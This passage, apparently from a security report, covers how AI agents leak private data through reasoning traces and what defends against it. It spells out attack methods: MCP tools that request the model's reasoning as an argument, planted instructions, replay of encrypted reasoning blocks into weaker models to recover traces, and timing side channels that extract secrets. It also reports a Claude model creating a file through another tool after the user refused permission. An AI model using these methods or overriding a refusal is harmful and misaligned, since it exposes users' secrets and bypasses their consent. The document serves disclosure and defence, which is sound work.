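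The standing instructions contained all 26 fields of the profile, so the reasoning could add data only when the model didn't reproduce those instructions in full. In each counted case, the trace revealed some of the data that the model had left out. A model that has learned to protect its instructions may not protect its reasoning equally well. The researchers don't report how often the instructions revealed data that the trace didn't. That comparison would probably favour the instructions, because a trace about the user's age is unlikely to mention the other 25 fields.

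In this test, the answer goes to the outside service that requested the data, whereas in the booking app from the first section it goes to the user. A restaurant owner who planted such an instruction in a listing would only cause the agent to show users their own data. To collect the data, the owner needs the agent to send something out, which agents do whenever they make a tool call.

### Tools that request too much

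A tool's builder chooses which arguments the tool accepts, and the model fills in each one from the text it has received and written so far. A reservation tool needs a date and a party size, but its builder can add an argument for anything else.

*Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, 2025), written for the AI security company HiddenLayer, shows that a tool can obtain a model's reasoning by requesting it as an input. Pearcy's test tool added two numbers and used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic developed for connecting models to outside tools. Besides the two numbers, the tool requested unrelated information. Claude's desktop app, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, supplied the conversation so far, the inputs and results of earlier calls to other tools, the app's standing instructions and the model's reasoning. Pearcy also showed that the tool could forward such data to an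 outside server. The tool's operator could therefore receive a medical question the user had asked earlier, along with any emails that another tool had fetched.

The app asked the user for permission before it ran the tool, but this is a weak safeguard. In one of Pearcy's tests, the user refused, and the model then used a tool from another server to create a file without asking again.

Two weeks later, *Beyond MCP* (McCauley, Kan and Bonner, 2025) reported a related weakness in other products. It affected Claude Opus 4 in the Claude desktop app, GPT-4o and o4-mini in the ChatGPT desktop app, and four models in the code editor Cursor. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models were also vulnerable through developer interfaces. In these tests, however, the user's own message described an imaginary tool, mainly to extract the standing instructions. A user could obtain a company's secrets this way,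 but already has access to their own private data. Of the two reports, only Pearcy's demonstrates a tool obtaining the reasoning trace, and only from Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Neither HiddenLayer report includes a response from the vendors. Pearcy recommended that apps refuse to run any tool that has arguments it never uses, and that people who install tools audit the code and watch their logs for suspicious arguments. These measures work only if the code is available, because an app can't check what a tool running on another company's server does with an argument.

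The security company Tenable ran similar experiments in April 2025, and its *MCP Prompt Injection* warns that a model may also invent the text it supplies when it doesn't know what belongs in an argument. When a tool requested the standing instructions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied what looked like a real passage about using tools. GPT-4o supplied different text each time, which Tenable took as a sign that the model had made it up.

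Pearcy addressed this doubt by turning on the display of Claude's reasoning and comparing it with the text the tool had received. The two were very similar, so the model had not simply invented its reasoning. But the comparison covers only one model, and Pearcy noted that the app didn't always respond in the same way. McCauley and colleagues had a better check for GPT-4o, because they had written the standing instructions for an imaginary bank's assistant themselves, and GPT-4o reproduced them. GPT-4o can evidently supply real text in an argument, even if it invented what Tenable saw.

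Tenable's objection matters most to an attacker who wants an exact copy of the trace, for example to train another model on it. An attacker who wants private data can use a loose paraphrase, as long as the medication in it is the one the user takes. The attacker may be unable to tell real details from invented ones, but the user loses privacy whenever the details are real.

Agents also send tools sensitive data that the task doesn't require. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran five models through 100 workplace scenarios each and checked the arguments of their tool calls. GPT-4o mini sent such data in 62% of scenarios, the lowest rate of the five, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86%.

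### Copies in messages, memory and monitoring systems

The main part of AgentLeak measures what agents tell each other. Each of its 1,000 scenarios, from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, gives the agents a store of private fields and a task that needs only a few of them, typically three of 29. A coordinating agent delegates work to a second agent, and the two share a memory. The researchers also ran every scenario with a single agent.

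Working in pairs made the final answers safer. They leaked in 27.2% of the runs with two agents, compared with 43.2% of those with one. But the messages between the agents contained unnecessary private data in 68.8% of runs, and the shared memory did in 46.7%. In 41.7% of runs, the final answer was clean while the messages or the memory were not, so a check of the answers alone would have passed them. The models differed widely:

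| Model | Leaked in the final answer | Leaked in messages between agents | Leaked only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

Most of these leaks did not reach an outsider. AgentLeak counts a leak whenever one agent gives another a field that the task doesn't require, even if both agents belong to the same company. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this strict standard on the grounds that data protection laws limit internal sharing and that an attacker who gains control of one agent receives whatever the others send it. The figures are best read as the amount of private data that such an attacker, or anyone with access to the stored messages, would find.

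Attacks explain little of the leakage in the benchmark. Messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without an attack, 70.6% of those with a weak attacker and 66.3% of those with a strong one. A smaller test without attacks had produced rates of only 28% to 35%. The researchers attribute the benchmark's higher overall rate to attacks, but their own breakdown contradicts this, and the difference more likely comes from the choice of scenarios or some other feature of the smaller test. They also report that 79.9% of attacks succeeded, but they counted any leak during an attack as a success, and many of those leaks would probably have happened without the attack.

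Filters on the final answer don't protect internal copies. In a test without attacks, one such filter reduced leakage in the answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removed any field the task didn't require from the messages and the memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mainly because the filter removed data that some agents needed.

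AgentLeak tested older models that don't write a separate reasoning trace. Its closest measure of leaks through reasoning comes from the system logs, which recorded the step-by-step thoughts the agents wrote before acting. In the sample of 100 scenarios, the logs contained unnecessary private data more often than the tool calls did. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 85% for the logs and 74% for the tool calls, so the agent sometimes kept private data out of its tool calls but still exposed it to anyone who could read the logs.

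Shared memory did not increase the number of runs that leaked, because whenever it contained unnecessary data, a message or the final answer did too. But it can keep the data for longer. If the booking agent saves its reasoning about the user's antidepressant as a note, an agent planning a work trip the next month may read the note and repeat it in a message to a travel agency. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, which studies how to train models to reason without personal data, describes logged and forwarded traces as "a persistent attack surface".

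Monitoring software makes another lasting copy. Developers use it to find out why an application is slow or gives wrong results, and many programs record monitoring data in the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines what a program should record about each call to a model. In April 2026, when the conventions were still in development, the basic record included the model's name, the number of tokens and any error. Programs should not record the standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's output, or the arguments and results of tool calls unless someone turns this on. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data.

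Developers often have good reason to record what an agent reads and writes, since without it they would struggle to work out why the agent chose the wrong restaurant. But the recording may also include the agent's reasoning. OpenTelemetry's Python code treats reasoning as a standard part of a message, alongside text and tool calls. Developers can use the recording setting to choose where the content goes, but it has no option to leave out only the reasoning. A program may offer its own filter, but developers have to know that they need one.

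The monitoring system can store only what the provider returns, which is a full trace from DeepSeek and at most a readable summary from OpenAI. The stored data may be visible to operations staff who have no other access to customer data, or to an outside company that hosts the system. For live applications with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the monitoring record. The developer can then let an engineer see that a booking took nine seconds without revealing why the user avoids wine.

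### Information-flow control

The leaks above are difficult to filter because the same fact can appear in many forms. A filter that searches for a drug's name will miss a remark that the user shouldn't drink alcohol, which may hint at the medication. Information-flow control avoids this problem by tracking where data came from rather than examining its content. The method is decades old in computer security, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) adapts it to AI agents.

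The software attaches a label to every piece of data. One part of the label lists who may read the data. If R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, then anything derived from both x and y has the readers

R(x) ∩ R(y)

which are the people on both lists. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two. The other part of the label records whether the data is trusted. Anything derived from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted.

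Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used for a given sentence. The software therefore assumes the model used all of it, and gives the output the combined label of the entire input. Before each tool call, ordinary program code checks the labels against two rules. The confidentiality rule lets the agent send data d to a set of recipients C only if C ⊆ R(d), meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader of d. The integrity rule lets the agent take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision. The model takes no part in these checks, so a planted instruction can't get them skipped by persuading the model.

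In the booking app, suppose the user, the developer and the provider may read the profile, and anyone may read the restaurant listings. Once the model has received both, only those three parties may read what it writes, including its reasoning trace. If a planted instruction leads the agent to put the user's health notes in the special requests field, the software blocks the call because the booking platform is not a permitted reader. It would also block the call if the agent had paraphrased the notes or inferred a diagnosis from them.

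But it would also block a legitimate reservation. The user's name and telephone number come from the profile, so the platform wouldn't be allowed to read them either. It couldn't even read the words "gluten-free", because the model wrote them after reading the profile. And under the integrity rule, the agent couldn't book anything once it had read a listing written by a restaurant owner.

The developer has to define exceptions to make such an agent useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established kinds. Declassification permits a specified release of private data, such as sending a telephone number to the booking platform. Endorsement allows the agent to treat selected outside data as trusted for a particular purpose. With these exceptions, a developer can write the standards of contextual privacy into the software, but only for situations the developer foresaw.

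The label on everything an agent has read also becomes stricter as the agent reads more, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that it can quickly become too restrictive for the agent to act. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to delay this. When a tool returns data that would tighten the label, FIDES stores the data outside the model's context and gives the model only a name for it. To forward three emails to a colleague, for example, the model can write a tool call that refers to the emails by name, and the software inserts the text.

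Some tasks depend on the contents of the hidden data. For these, FIDES passes the data to a second model that has no tools, and it can limit that model's reply to a fixed format, such as yes or no. An instruction planted in the data could still cause a wrong answer, but a one-word reply can't carry a new instruction to the main model. The main model also can't copy a hidden fact into its trace, because it never received the fact. If the second model writes its own trace, though, that trace may contain the fact.

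Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded once the software enforced the rules, either with FIDES or with an ordinary agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
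|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Enforcing the rules on an ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it completed, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. Many of the tasks failed because the rules were meant to block them. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of hidden data. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the names better and raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

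*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) later tested 105 AgentDojo attacks on agents built to two related designs, and every model resisted all of them even with the rules turned off. Resisting these attacks therefore no longer shows that the rules add anything. The argument for the rules is now that they should also work against attacks nobody has tried yet, because they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

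The guarantee covers the direct copying of data but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent skips every restaurant with a wine-pairing menu, the booking platform might infer that the user avoids alcohol. Costa and colleagues also assume that outsiders can't see the model's responses. Their rules check only tool calls, so they would catch a tool that requests the reasoning trace, but not reasoning that appears in an answer or that a monitoring system records. To cover those copies, a developer would have to treat the answer and the log as recipients too, each with its own list of readers.

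Two systems from late 2026 reduce this drawback in different ways. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) applies the method to agents that run commands on a computer. Because a command's effects are hard to predict, Flowsh observes which files and websites the command reads and updates the label as the command runs. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the computer. It also stores the label with each file, so a note saved by one agent keeps its restrictions when another agent opens it later.

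When a transfer breaks the rules, Flowsh can ask the user to approve it. Such requests protect users only if users read them. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox (an isolated environment with fixed limits) that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of the 19 planted attacks succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker control everything the model wrote after reading the planted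 text.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that allows more transfers by also checking the content. An assistant that has read a diagnosis, for example, can still send a message that doesn't reveal it. FlowSeal labels private records by their owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares something. Where necessary, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the protected records. This model isn't given the conversation, so an outsider who manipulates the assistant can't use the same conversation to manipulate the check.

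FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the five defences that Shim and colleagues compared it with. Across eight attacks, it leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the private items. Some leakage can remain because FlowSeal relies on a language model's judgement, which may miss a well-disguised disclosure. The researchers did not test prompt injection, so the results apply to outsiders who coax data from an assistant in conversation, not to instructions hidden in what it reads.

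## Encrypted reasoning blocks and secrets in published session logs

Publishing a session log can expose secrets even if the log contains the reasoning trace only as encrypted blocks, which people can't read just by opening it. In August 2026, researchers recovered the text inside encrypted reasoning blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They found passwords, access keys and home addresses in blocks that developers had published with their logs.

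### Why the client carries the trace

Keeping the trace on the client suits customers who forbid the provider to retain their data, and it saves the provider storage. It also lets developers drop old turns from a long conversation, return to an earlier point and try something else, or move the conversation to a cheaper model.

Providers encrypt reasoning traces partly to protect them from competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Providers also need to stop clients from changing a trace, because the model continues from the text a client sends back as if it were its own earlier reasoning, and an altered trace could steer what it does next.

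### How authenticated encryption works

Basic encryption hides text but doesn't always reveal tampering. Authenticated encryption does both, and a version called authenticated encryption with associated data can also tie the encrypted text to a context, such as the account it belongs to.

To encrypt a trace P, the provider uses a secret key K, a nonce N (a number that it uses only once with that key) and the associated data A, which describes the context. The result is a ciphertext C, which is the unreadable text, and a tag T, which is a short code for detecting changes:

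(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

The client receives the nonce, the ciphertext and the tag, but not the key. When the client returns them, the provider runs the reverse operation:

Decrypt(K, N, A, C, T) = P, or an error

The tag depends on the key, the nonce, the associated data and the ciphertext. If anyone changes a single character of the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and the provider rejects the block. Nobody can calculate a valid new tag without the key.

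The associated data lets the provider reject a block even if nobody has changed it. Suppose the provider includes account number 1234 when it encrypts the booking agent's trace. If account 5678 later sends the same block, the provider puts 5678 into the calculation, the tag doesn't match, and the provider returns an error. If the provider had left out the account number, it would accept the block from any account. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the providers' blocks had this weakness. The tag protected the content of the trace but didn't tie it to the user or conversation it came from.

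By July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its encrypted reasoning blocks, so outsiders had to work out the design from how the services responded. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green noticed that the blocks grew when the model reasoned for longer and that any change to the ciphertext produced an error. Green guessed that OpenAI's blocks follow Fernet, a standard for encrypted messages. Anthropic calls its encrypted field a "signature", but Green found no sign of a digital signature in it.

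Green also considered the 12-byte nonces in Anthropic's blocks "probably a bit too short". In common encryption methods, using a nonce twice with the same key can reveal information about both texts. A 12-byte nonce has 2^96 possible values. If the provider chooses them at random, the chance that any two of n blocks share a nonce is about n²/2^97. This is negligible for one customer with a million blocks, but rises to about six in a million for a trillion blocks from all customers under one key, which is still small but much harder to ignore.

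### Replay across sessions and accounts

Green became interested in the blocks in May 2026, when a newly installed agent produced an error message about a signature in Claude's reasoning. The services rejected altered blocks but accepted replay, which means sending an unaltered block back in a new setting. A block from one session worked in another session, and even in another customer's account with the same provider. OpenAI also accepted blocks across models, while the Claude models did so less reliably.

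Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers, and said the key doesn't change often. This matters most to customers who have asked the provider to retain none of their data. Even if the provider doesn't store their traces, the traces in their own logs are encrypted with that shared key.

To test whether a model uses a replayed block that the service accepts, Green had a model reason about a social security number in one session, then replayed the block in a new session on a different account. The model in the new session produced the same number without being asked for it. However, when Green told the first model not to reveal a piece of data, the model in the second session mostly followed that instruction. Green suspected that some request would extract the data, but didn't find one.

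Green reported the replays to both companies, along with a second finding about what the length and timing of hidden reasoning reveal. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the results, and Green's test scripts arrived too late to change that response. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called Anthropic's decision "fine", took the two replies as permission to publish, and posted *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* on 29 May. The post still advised both companies to stop accepting blocks across sessions and accounts before someone found a harmful use for them.

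### How a weaker model revealed a stronger model's trace

Panfilov and colleagues found such a use within weeks. They sent encrypted blocks from stronger models to weaker models from the same provider and got the weaker models to write out the text. Providers train their strongest models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but their cheaper models often have weaker protections. Because the provider decrypts a block for whichever model receives it, an attacker could extract the trace through the least protected model that could read it.

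The researchers distinguish three kinds of compatibility, each with legitimate uses:

- **In- and cross-session compatibility** means that a user can return blocks in a different order or in a different session. Developers rely on this when they shorten or edit a conversation's history.
- **Cross-user compatibility** means that one user can return a block from another user's session. This allows someone to continue an agent run that a colleague has shared.
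- **Cross-model compatibility** means that one model can read a block produced by another. This allows a user to switch to a cheaper model without losing the earlier reasoning.

In July 2026, the Gemini models that the researchers tested could all read one another's encrypted reasoning blocks. The Claude models could too, except that only Claude Fable 5 could read the blocks it produced. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read each other's blocks and those from all earlier generations, but older models couldn't read blocks from GPT-5.6 models.

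A competitor seeking training data needs only cross-model compatibility, because it can use blocks from its own account. Someone seeking another person's secrets also needs cross-user compatibility and a copy of that person's blocks. The researchers also recovered harmful information that a model had reasoned about but left out of its answer, and showed that an attacker could plant instructions inside a block.

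Only the providers have the original reasoning text, so the researchers could compare only its length with that of the recovered text. They used the number of reasoning tokens that each provider reports for billing, on 120 programming problems per model. In their summary for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of recovered to original length was 1.00 for all three providers, and that 82% to 89% of the traces were within 5% of their original length. The recovered traces were about five times as long as the providers' summaries, and in some cases they showed that a summary had misrepresented the reasoning.

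Matching lengths don't prove that the words match. Better evidence comes from ClawBench, a test in which agents carry out everyday online tasks for an invented person. The researchers knew this person's details in advance and found the name and email address in traces recovered from both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A weaker model inventing plausible reasoning would be unlikely to produce the right email address.

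The method was also cheap. Recovering 10,000 long traces would have cost about $720 at the prices of the time, or seven cents each, and someone else had already paid the provider to generate the reasoning.

### What the published logs contained

Developers publish session logs so others can reproduce an experiment or see how an agent solved a problem. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 agent runs from GitHub and Hugging Face. They recovered text from 315,320 encrypted blocks in these runs, 237,209 from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude models.

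The text was then searched for private data in two stages. First, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged items that might be sensitive in 27,165 blocks, or 8.6% of the total. Many of these items were harmless, such as placeholders and the names of settings without their values. A language model then judged 6,950 of the flagged blocks more strictly and found genuine private data in 1,028.

This is 0.3% of all blocks, but the average run contained 47 blocks, so publishing a whole run was riskier. At least one sensitive item appeared in 328 runs, or 4.9%. Both percentages include runs from benchmarks like ClawBench, where much of the personal data is invented, but they may also leave out some leaks if the second stage never examined the other 20,215 flagged blocks.

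The paper gives several totals for the items it found, because it counts different sets of runs and different types of data. All of them count distinct values, so a password that appears in ten blocks counts once. An appendix provides the numbers needed to reconcile them:

| Type of item | All runs | Genuine user sessions | Genuine user sessions, found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
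| Credentials (passwords and keys) | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The counts of 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials in the paper's summary include benchmark runs. The paper's total of 912 adds 363 technical identifiers to these but leaves out the 29 items in the "other" category. The figure of 704 covers all four categories and excludes benchmark runs, so it is the best guide to what real users exposed.

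The 704 items vary greatly in importance. They include 62 API keys, which give software access to a paid or private service, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. The personal information includes 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 email addresses. But 279 items are just the locations of files or code repositories. The count of technical identifiers is less reliable than the others because the instructions for the second stage were to reject file paths.

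The results also don't show how many of the credentials still worked. The second stage judged only whether a key or password looked genuine, and it was instructed to ignore any statement that the key had expired or was only for testing. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them.

Most of the 704 items also appeared in readable text elsewhere in the same logs. Only 64 appeared in the reasoning alone, including 11 API keys, 3 access tokens and 2 passwords, so the encrypted blocks added about 10% to what the users had already exposed. Panfilov and colleagues say this share is not their main concern, because the 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks even if every user had removed all the secrets from the visible text.

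The researchers suggest two explanations for the 64 items. The user may have deleted the secret from the visible text before publishing the log, or the agent may have brought it in from a memory of earlier sessions. The weaker model may also have miscopied some of these values, since there was no visible text to check them against.

The scan covered only logs that people had chosen to publish. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets, which is plausible because people tend to be less careful with files they don't intend to share. Private logs can also contain many encrypted reasoning blocks. In *AIの思考ログは、暗号化されているから安全ではなかった*, the Japanese software developer jqit_suwa counted 5,419 of them in local files from Anthropic's coding agent, totaling 19.6 megabytes of unreadable text.

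### How cleaning a log put secrets into it

Many of the users who published secrets had probably tried to be careful. Panfilov and colleagues found that secrets often entered the trace when a user asked the agent to anonymise or clean up the session. The agent reread the history and listed the values it had to remove in its reasoning. In one published run, GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was preparing a repository for publication on GitHub and repeated in its trace the API keys that had to be removed first.

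Models did the same thing when they wrote down a user's age before deciding whether to share it. In another published session, a user had pasted an API key into the chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 quoted the key in its trace, then concluded that its answer should warn the user without repeating the key. The encrypted block was unsafe to publish because it contained the quoted key, even though the answer was safe.

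Suppose the developer of the booking app wants to publish Friday's run to report a bug, and asks the agent to remove the user's health notes from the log. The agent replaces the antidepressant's name with a placeholder wherever it occurs in the messages. The developer then searches the file for the name and finds nothing. But the agent's latest trace, which is now in the log as an encrypted block, may include the drug's name because the agent was reasoning about removing it.

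Software that searches logs for secrets can't find them in an encrypted reasoning block, because it can examine only readable text. The developer can't decrypt the block to remove just the secret, so the only safe course is to delete the whole block.

### Proposed repairs and their costs

The provider could keep the trace on its server and give the client only a random identifier. A published log would then contain no ciphertext to decrypt. OpenAI and Google already offer this, but Panfilov and colleagues note that it requires more storage and makes the service more complex. It also doesn't suit customers who forbid the provider to keep their data. The provider would still have to check who is presenting an identifier, or a stranger could copy one from a log and use it just like an encrypted block.

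**Binding to the user.** The provider could include the user's account in the associated data, as in the example of accounts 1234 and 5678. This is the easiest of the proposed repairs to implement, since the provider already knows which account makes each request and doesn't need to store anything new. It would have prevented strangers from recovering secrets from published logs. It would mainly inconvenience people who want to continue a run that someone else has shared. It wouldn't stop a competitor from replaying blocks from its own account.

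**Binding to the conversation.** To limit replay within an account, Panfilov and colleagues propose tying each block to its session and to the block before it. They use a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If τₙ is the trace in block n, then the value bound into the next block is

aₙ₊₁ = H(user ∥ session ∥ H(τₙ ∥ s₂) ∥ s₁)

where ∥ means joining texts end to end, and s₁ and s₂ are extra values called salts that make the fingerprints harder to guess. If someone takes block 8 out of its session and sends it alone, the provider can't match it to block 7 and rejects it.

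This would also break some legitimate uses. Agents on long runs often delete old turns to shorten their history, and if block 7 is deleted, the provider can no longer verify block 8. The researchers suggest arranging the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, where each fingerprint summarises the ones below it. The provider keeps only the top of the tree, or the tops of a few branches, and can still check that the remaining blocks are in the right order. A user who returns to an earlier point and tries something else starts a new branch.

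This repair makes it harder to extract traces from single blocks on a large scale, but an attacker could still replay a whole conversation in its original order. It therefore offers little protection to someone who has published a complete log. For published logs, binding blocks to the user matters more.

The researchers also suggest that a provider should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary agents, because their software resends earlier blocks with every request. The provider would have to keep a record of past requests to distinguish normal repetition from suspicious repetition.

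**Restrictions on models.** A provider could reject any reasoning block that a different model produced. This would have stopped the attack on stronger models through weaker ones, but users who switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task would lose the reasoning so far. Providers could also train all their models, including the cheaper ones, to refuse to copy out their reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues leave this to future work, and it would depend on the model recognising every such request.

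**Revocation.** A provider that notices suspicious replays could revoke the replayed blocks with almost no effect on other users. In this attack, the replays went to the weaker models, so a provider that monitored only its strongest models would have missed them.

No one can add a user or a conversation to blocks that are already public, so the provider would have to retire the old keys and refuse every block that depends on them. That would make the published traces permanently unreadable, but it would also prevent customers from resuming old sessions, including paused agent runs. Panfilov and colleagues therefore suggest a transition period in which customers can prove that they own a session and receive new blocks for it. The old blocks would remain valid until that period ends.

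Users can delete encrypted reasoning blocks before publishing a log, without waiting for the provider to act. The visible messages and tool calls remain, so readers can still follow most of what the agent did. But they can't resume the run with its original reasoning, which matters to researchers who would then have to repeat hours of expensive work. Deleting the blocks from a log that is already public doesn't remove them from copies that others have downloaded.

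A provider could also discard the trace after each turn, leaving no block to return or publish. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models offer this option. But the agent would lose its earlier reasoning, which can make its later work worse.

All the repairs that keep the trace available have the same limit. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, so the provider must decrypt the trace for the model. Someone who can send requests to that model may be able to prompt it to reveal the trace, however good the encryption is. Panfilov and colleagues call the blocks "semi-hidden" for this reason and advise users never to rely on them to keep information confidential.

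### What the providers fixed

Before publishing their results, Panfilov and colleagues informed the affected providers, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the providers acknowledged the report, and by August 2026 the attacks no longer worked. According to the summary for Snyk, this was mainly due to stricter checks on blocks. One example in the summary is adding session information so that a block is valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it.

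In October, Becker (2026) reported in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* that the security company Xint had found another way to obtain raw traces from OpenAI's models. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October. Becker explains that OpenAI's August repair had blocked replay into a different model, but not into the same one. OpenAI's blocks were therefore less tightly bound to their context than the example in the Snyk summary suggests.

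Anthropic has added further protection in stages through a measure called "preserved thinking". According to an Anthropic support page, it covers all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 through the developer interface. For Fable 5.1 and the current Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The attacks by Panfilov and colleagues had stopped working before that date.

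According to *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic says its new defences reduced suspected extraction of reasoning by up to 99%. That figure is the best result rather than the average, and Anthropic can count only the attempts it recognises.

Attackers can also try to obtain reasoning without encrypted blocks. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) got several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to write out text that resembles their hidden reasoning. Stricter checks on blocks can't prevent this. But the method doesn't reveal the contents of blocks that other people have published, because the text comes from the attacker's own new requests.

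Logs published before August 2026 may still be exposed. The known attacks have stopped working, but the researchers describe retiring the old keys as the only way to make existing blocks permanently unreadable, and they don't report that any provider has done so. If a provider still accepts the old blocks, someone who finds a new weakness could use it on logs saved years earlier. In a comment on Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026), a blog post about the research, a reader quotes the security company NSFOCUS as warning that old logs could still be decoded. The quotation mentions no test, so it adds little evidence.

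Someone may also have recovered secrets from public logs before the repairs, since Green had described replay across accounts in May. Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone who shared a log with its encrypted blocks to treat any sensitive information in the reasoning as exposed. This means replacing passwords and API keys, which makes any stolen copies useless. People whose names, addresses or medical details were in the blocks have no comparable remedy.

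## What the length and timing of hidden reasoning give away

Encrypting a reasoning trace hides its words but not its length. If a model reasons for longer in one case than in another, an observer can tell the cases apart without reading the trace. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives the same refusal whenever a user asks about another patient, but takes two seconds if that patient has no psychiatric history and nine seconds if they do. The delay reveals whether the patient has a psychiatric history. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel.

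Side channels are much older than language models. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover the secret keys of RSA and other encryption systems by measuring how long their calculations took (*DALC-CT*, 2026).

Observers can measure different things depending on their position. A developer who uses a provider's service directly receives a count of the reasoning tokens and the encrypted reasoning block, whose size grows with the length of the trace. A person using the developer's app can usually measure only the response time. Someone on the same network can record the size and timing of the encrypted packets that pass between the app and the user.

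### A secret byte in the instructions

Matthew Green tested this leak in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the May 2026 post that also described replaying encrypted blocks. Green put a one-byte secret (eight bits, each 0 or 1) in an application's standing instructions and told the model never to reveal it. Acting as a malicious user, Green then asked for a task that needed little reasoning if a particular bit was 0 and a lot if it was 1, but gave the same visible answer either way. The model could comply without breaking its instructions because it used the secret only in its hidden reasoning.

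Green ran 80 trials, ten for each bit, and sorted the responses into short and long. The difference appeared in encrypted block size, token count and response time, so an attacker with only a chat window could use it too. Green reports extracting application secrets this way, but presents the results as charts and gives no error rate.

Repeated trials matter because a single response can be slow for unrelated reasons. If one measurement identifies a bit correctly 80% of the time, the chance of getting all eight bits of a character right is only 17%. Taking the majority of nine measurements for each bit raises that chance to 85%. The repetition also makes the method slow, since a 20-character password would take 1,600 requests at ten trials per bit.

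Green then tried and failed to recover the standing instructions that OpenAI and Anthropic give their own models. The GPT-5 and Claude models have no such instructions when a developer calls them directly. Both still generated responses saying that they had some, and produced plausible but invented text when Green pressed further, so each apparent success was false. An attacker who can't check the text against another source could also mistake it for real instructions. The public ChatGPT and Claude websites do use standing instructions, but Green did not test them.

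Older models may also differ. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained text from OpenAI's o4-mini that matched publicly reported instructions for its developer interface.

### Evidence from answers and network traffic

Other researchers have measured similar leaks in visible answers. A model writes its tokens one at a time, so the response time T is roughly

T ≈ T₀ + n × t

where T₀ is the delay before the first token, n is the number of tokens and t is the time per token. Hidden reasoning tokens count towards n just as visible ones do.

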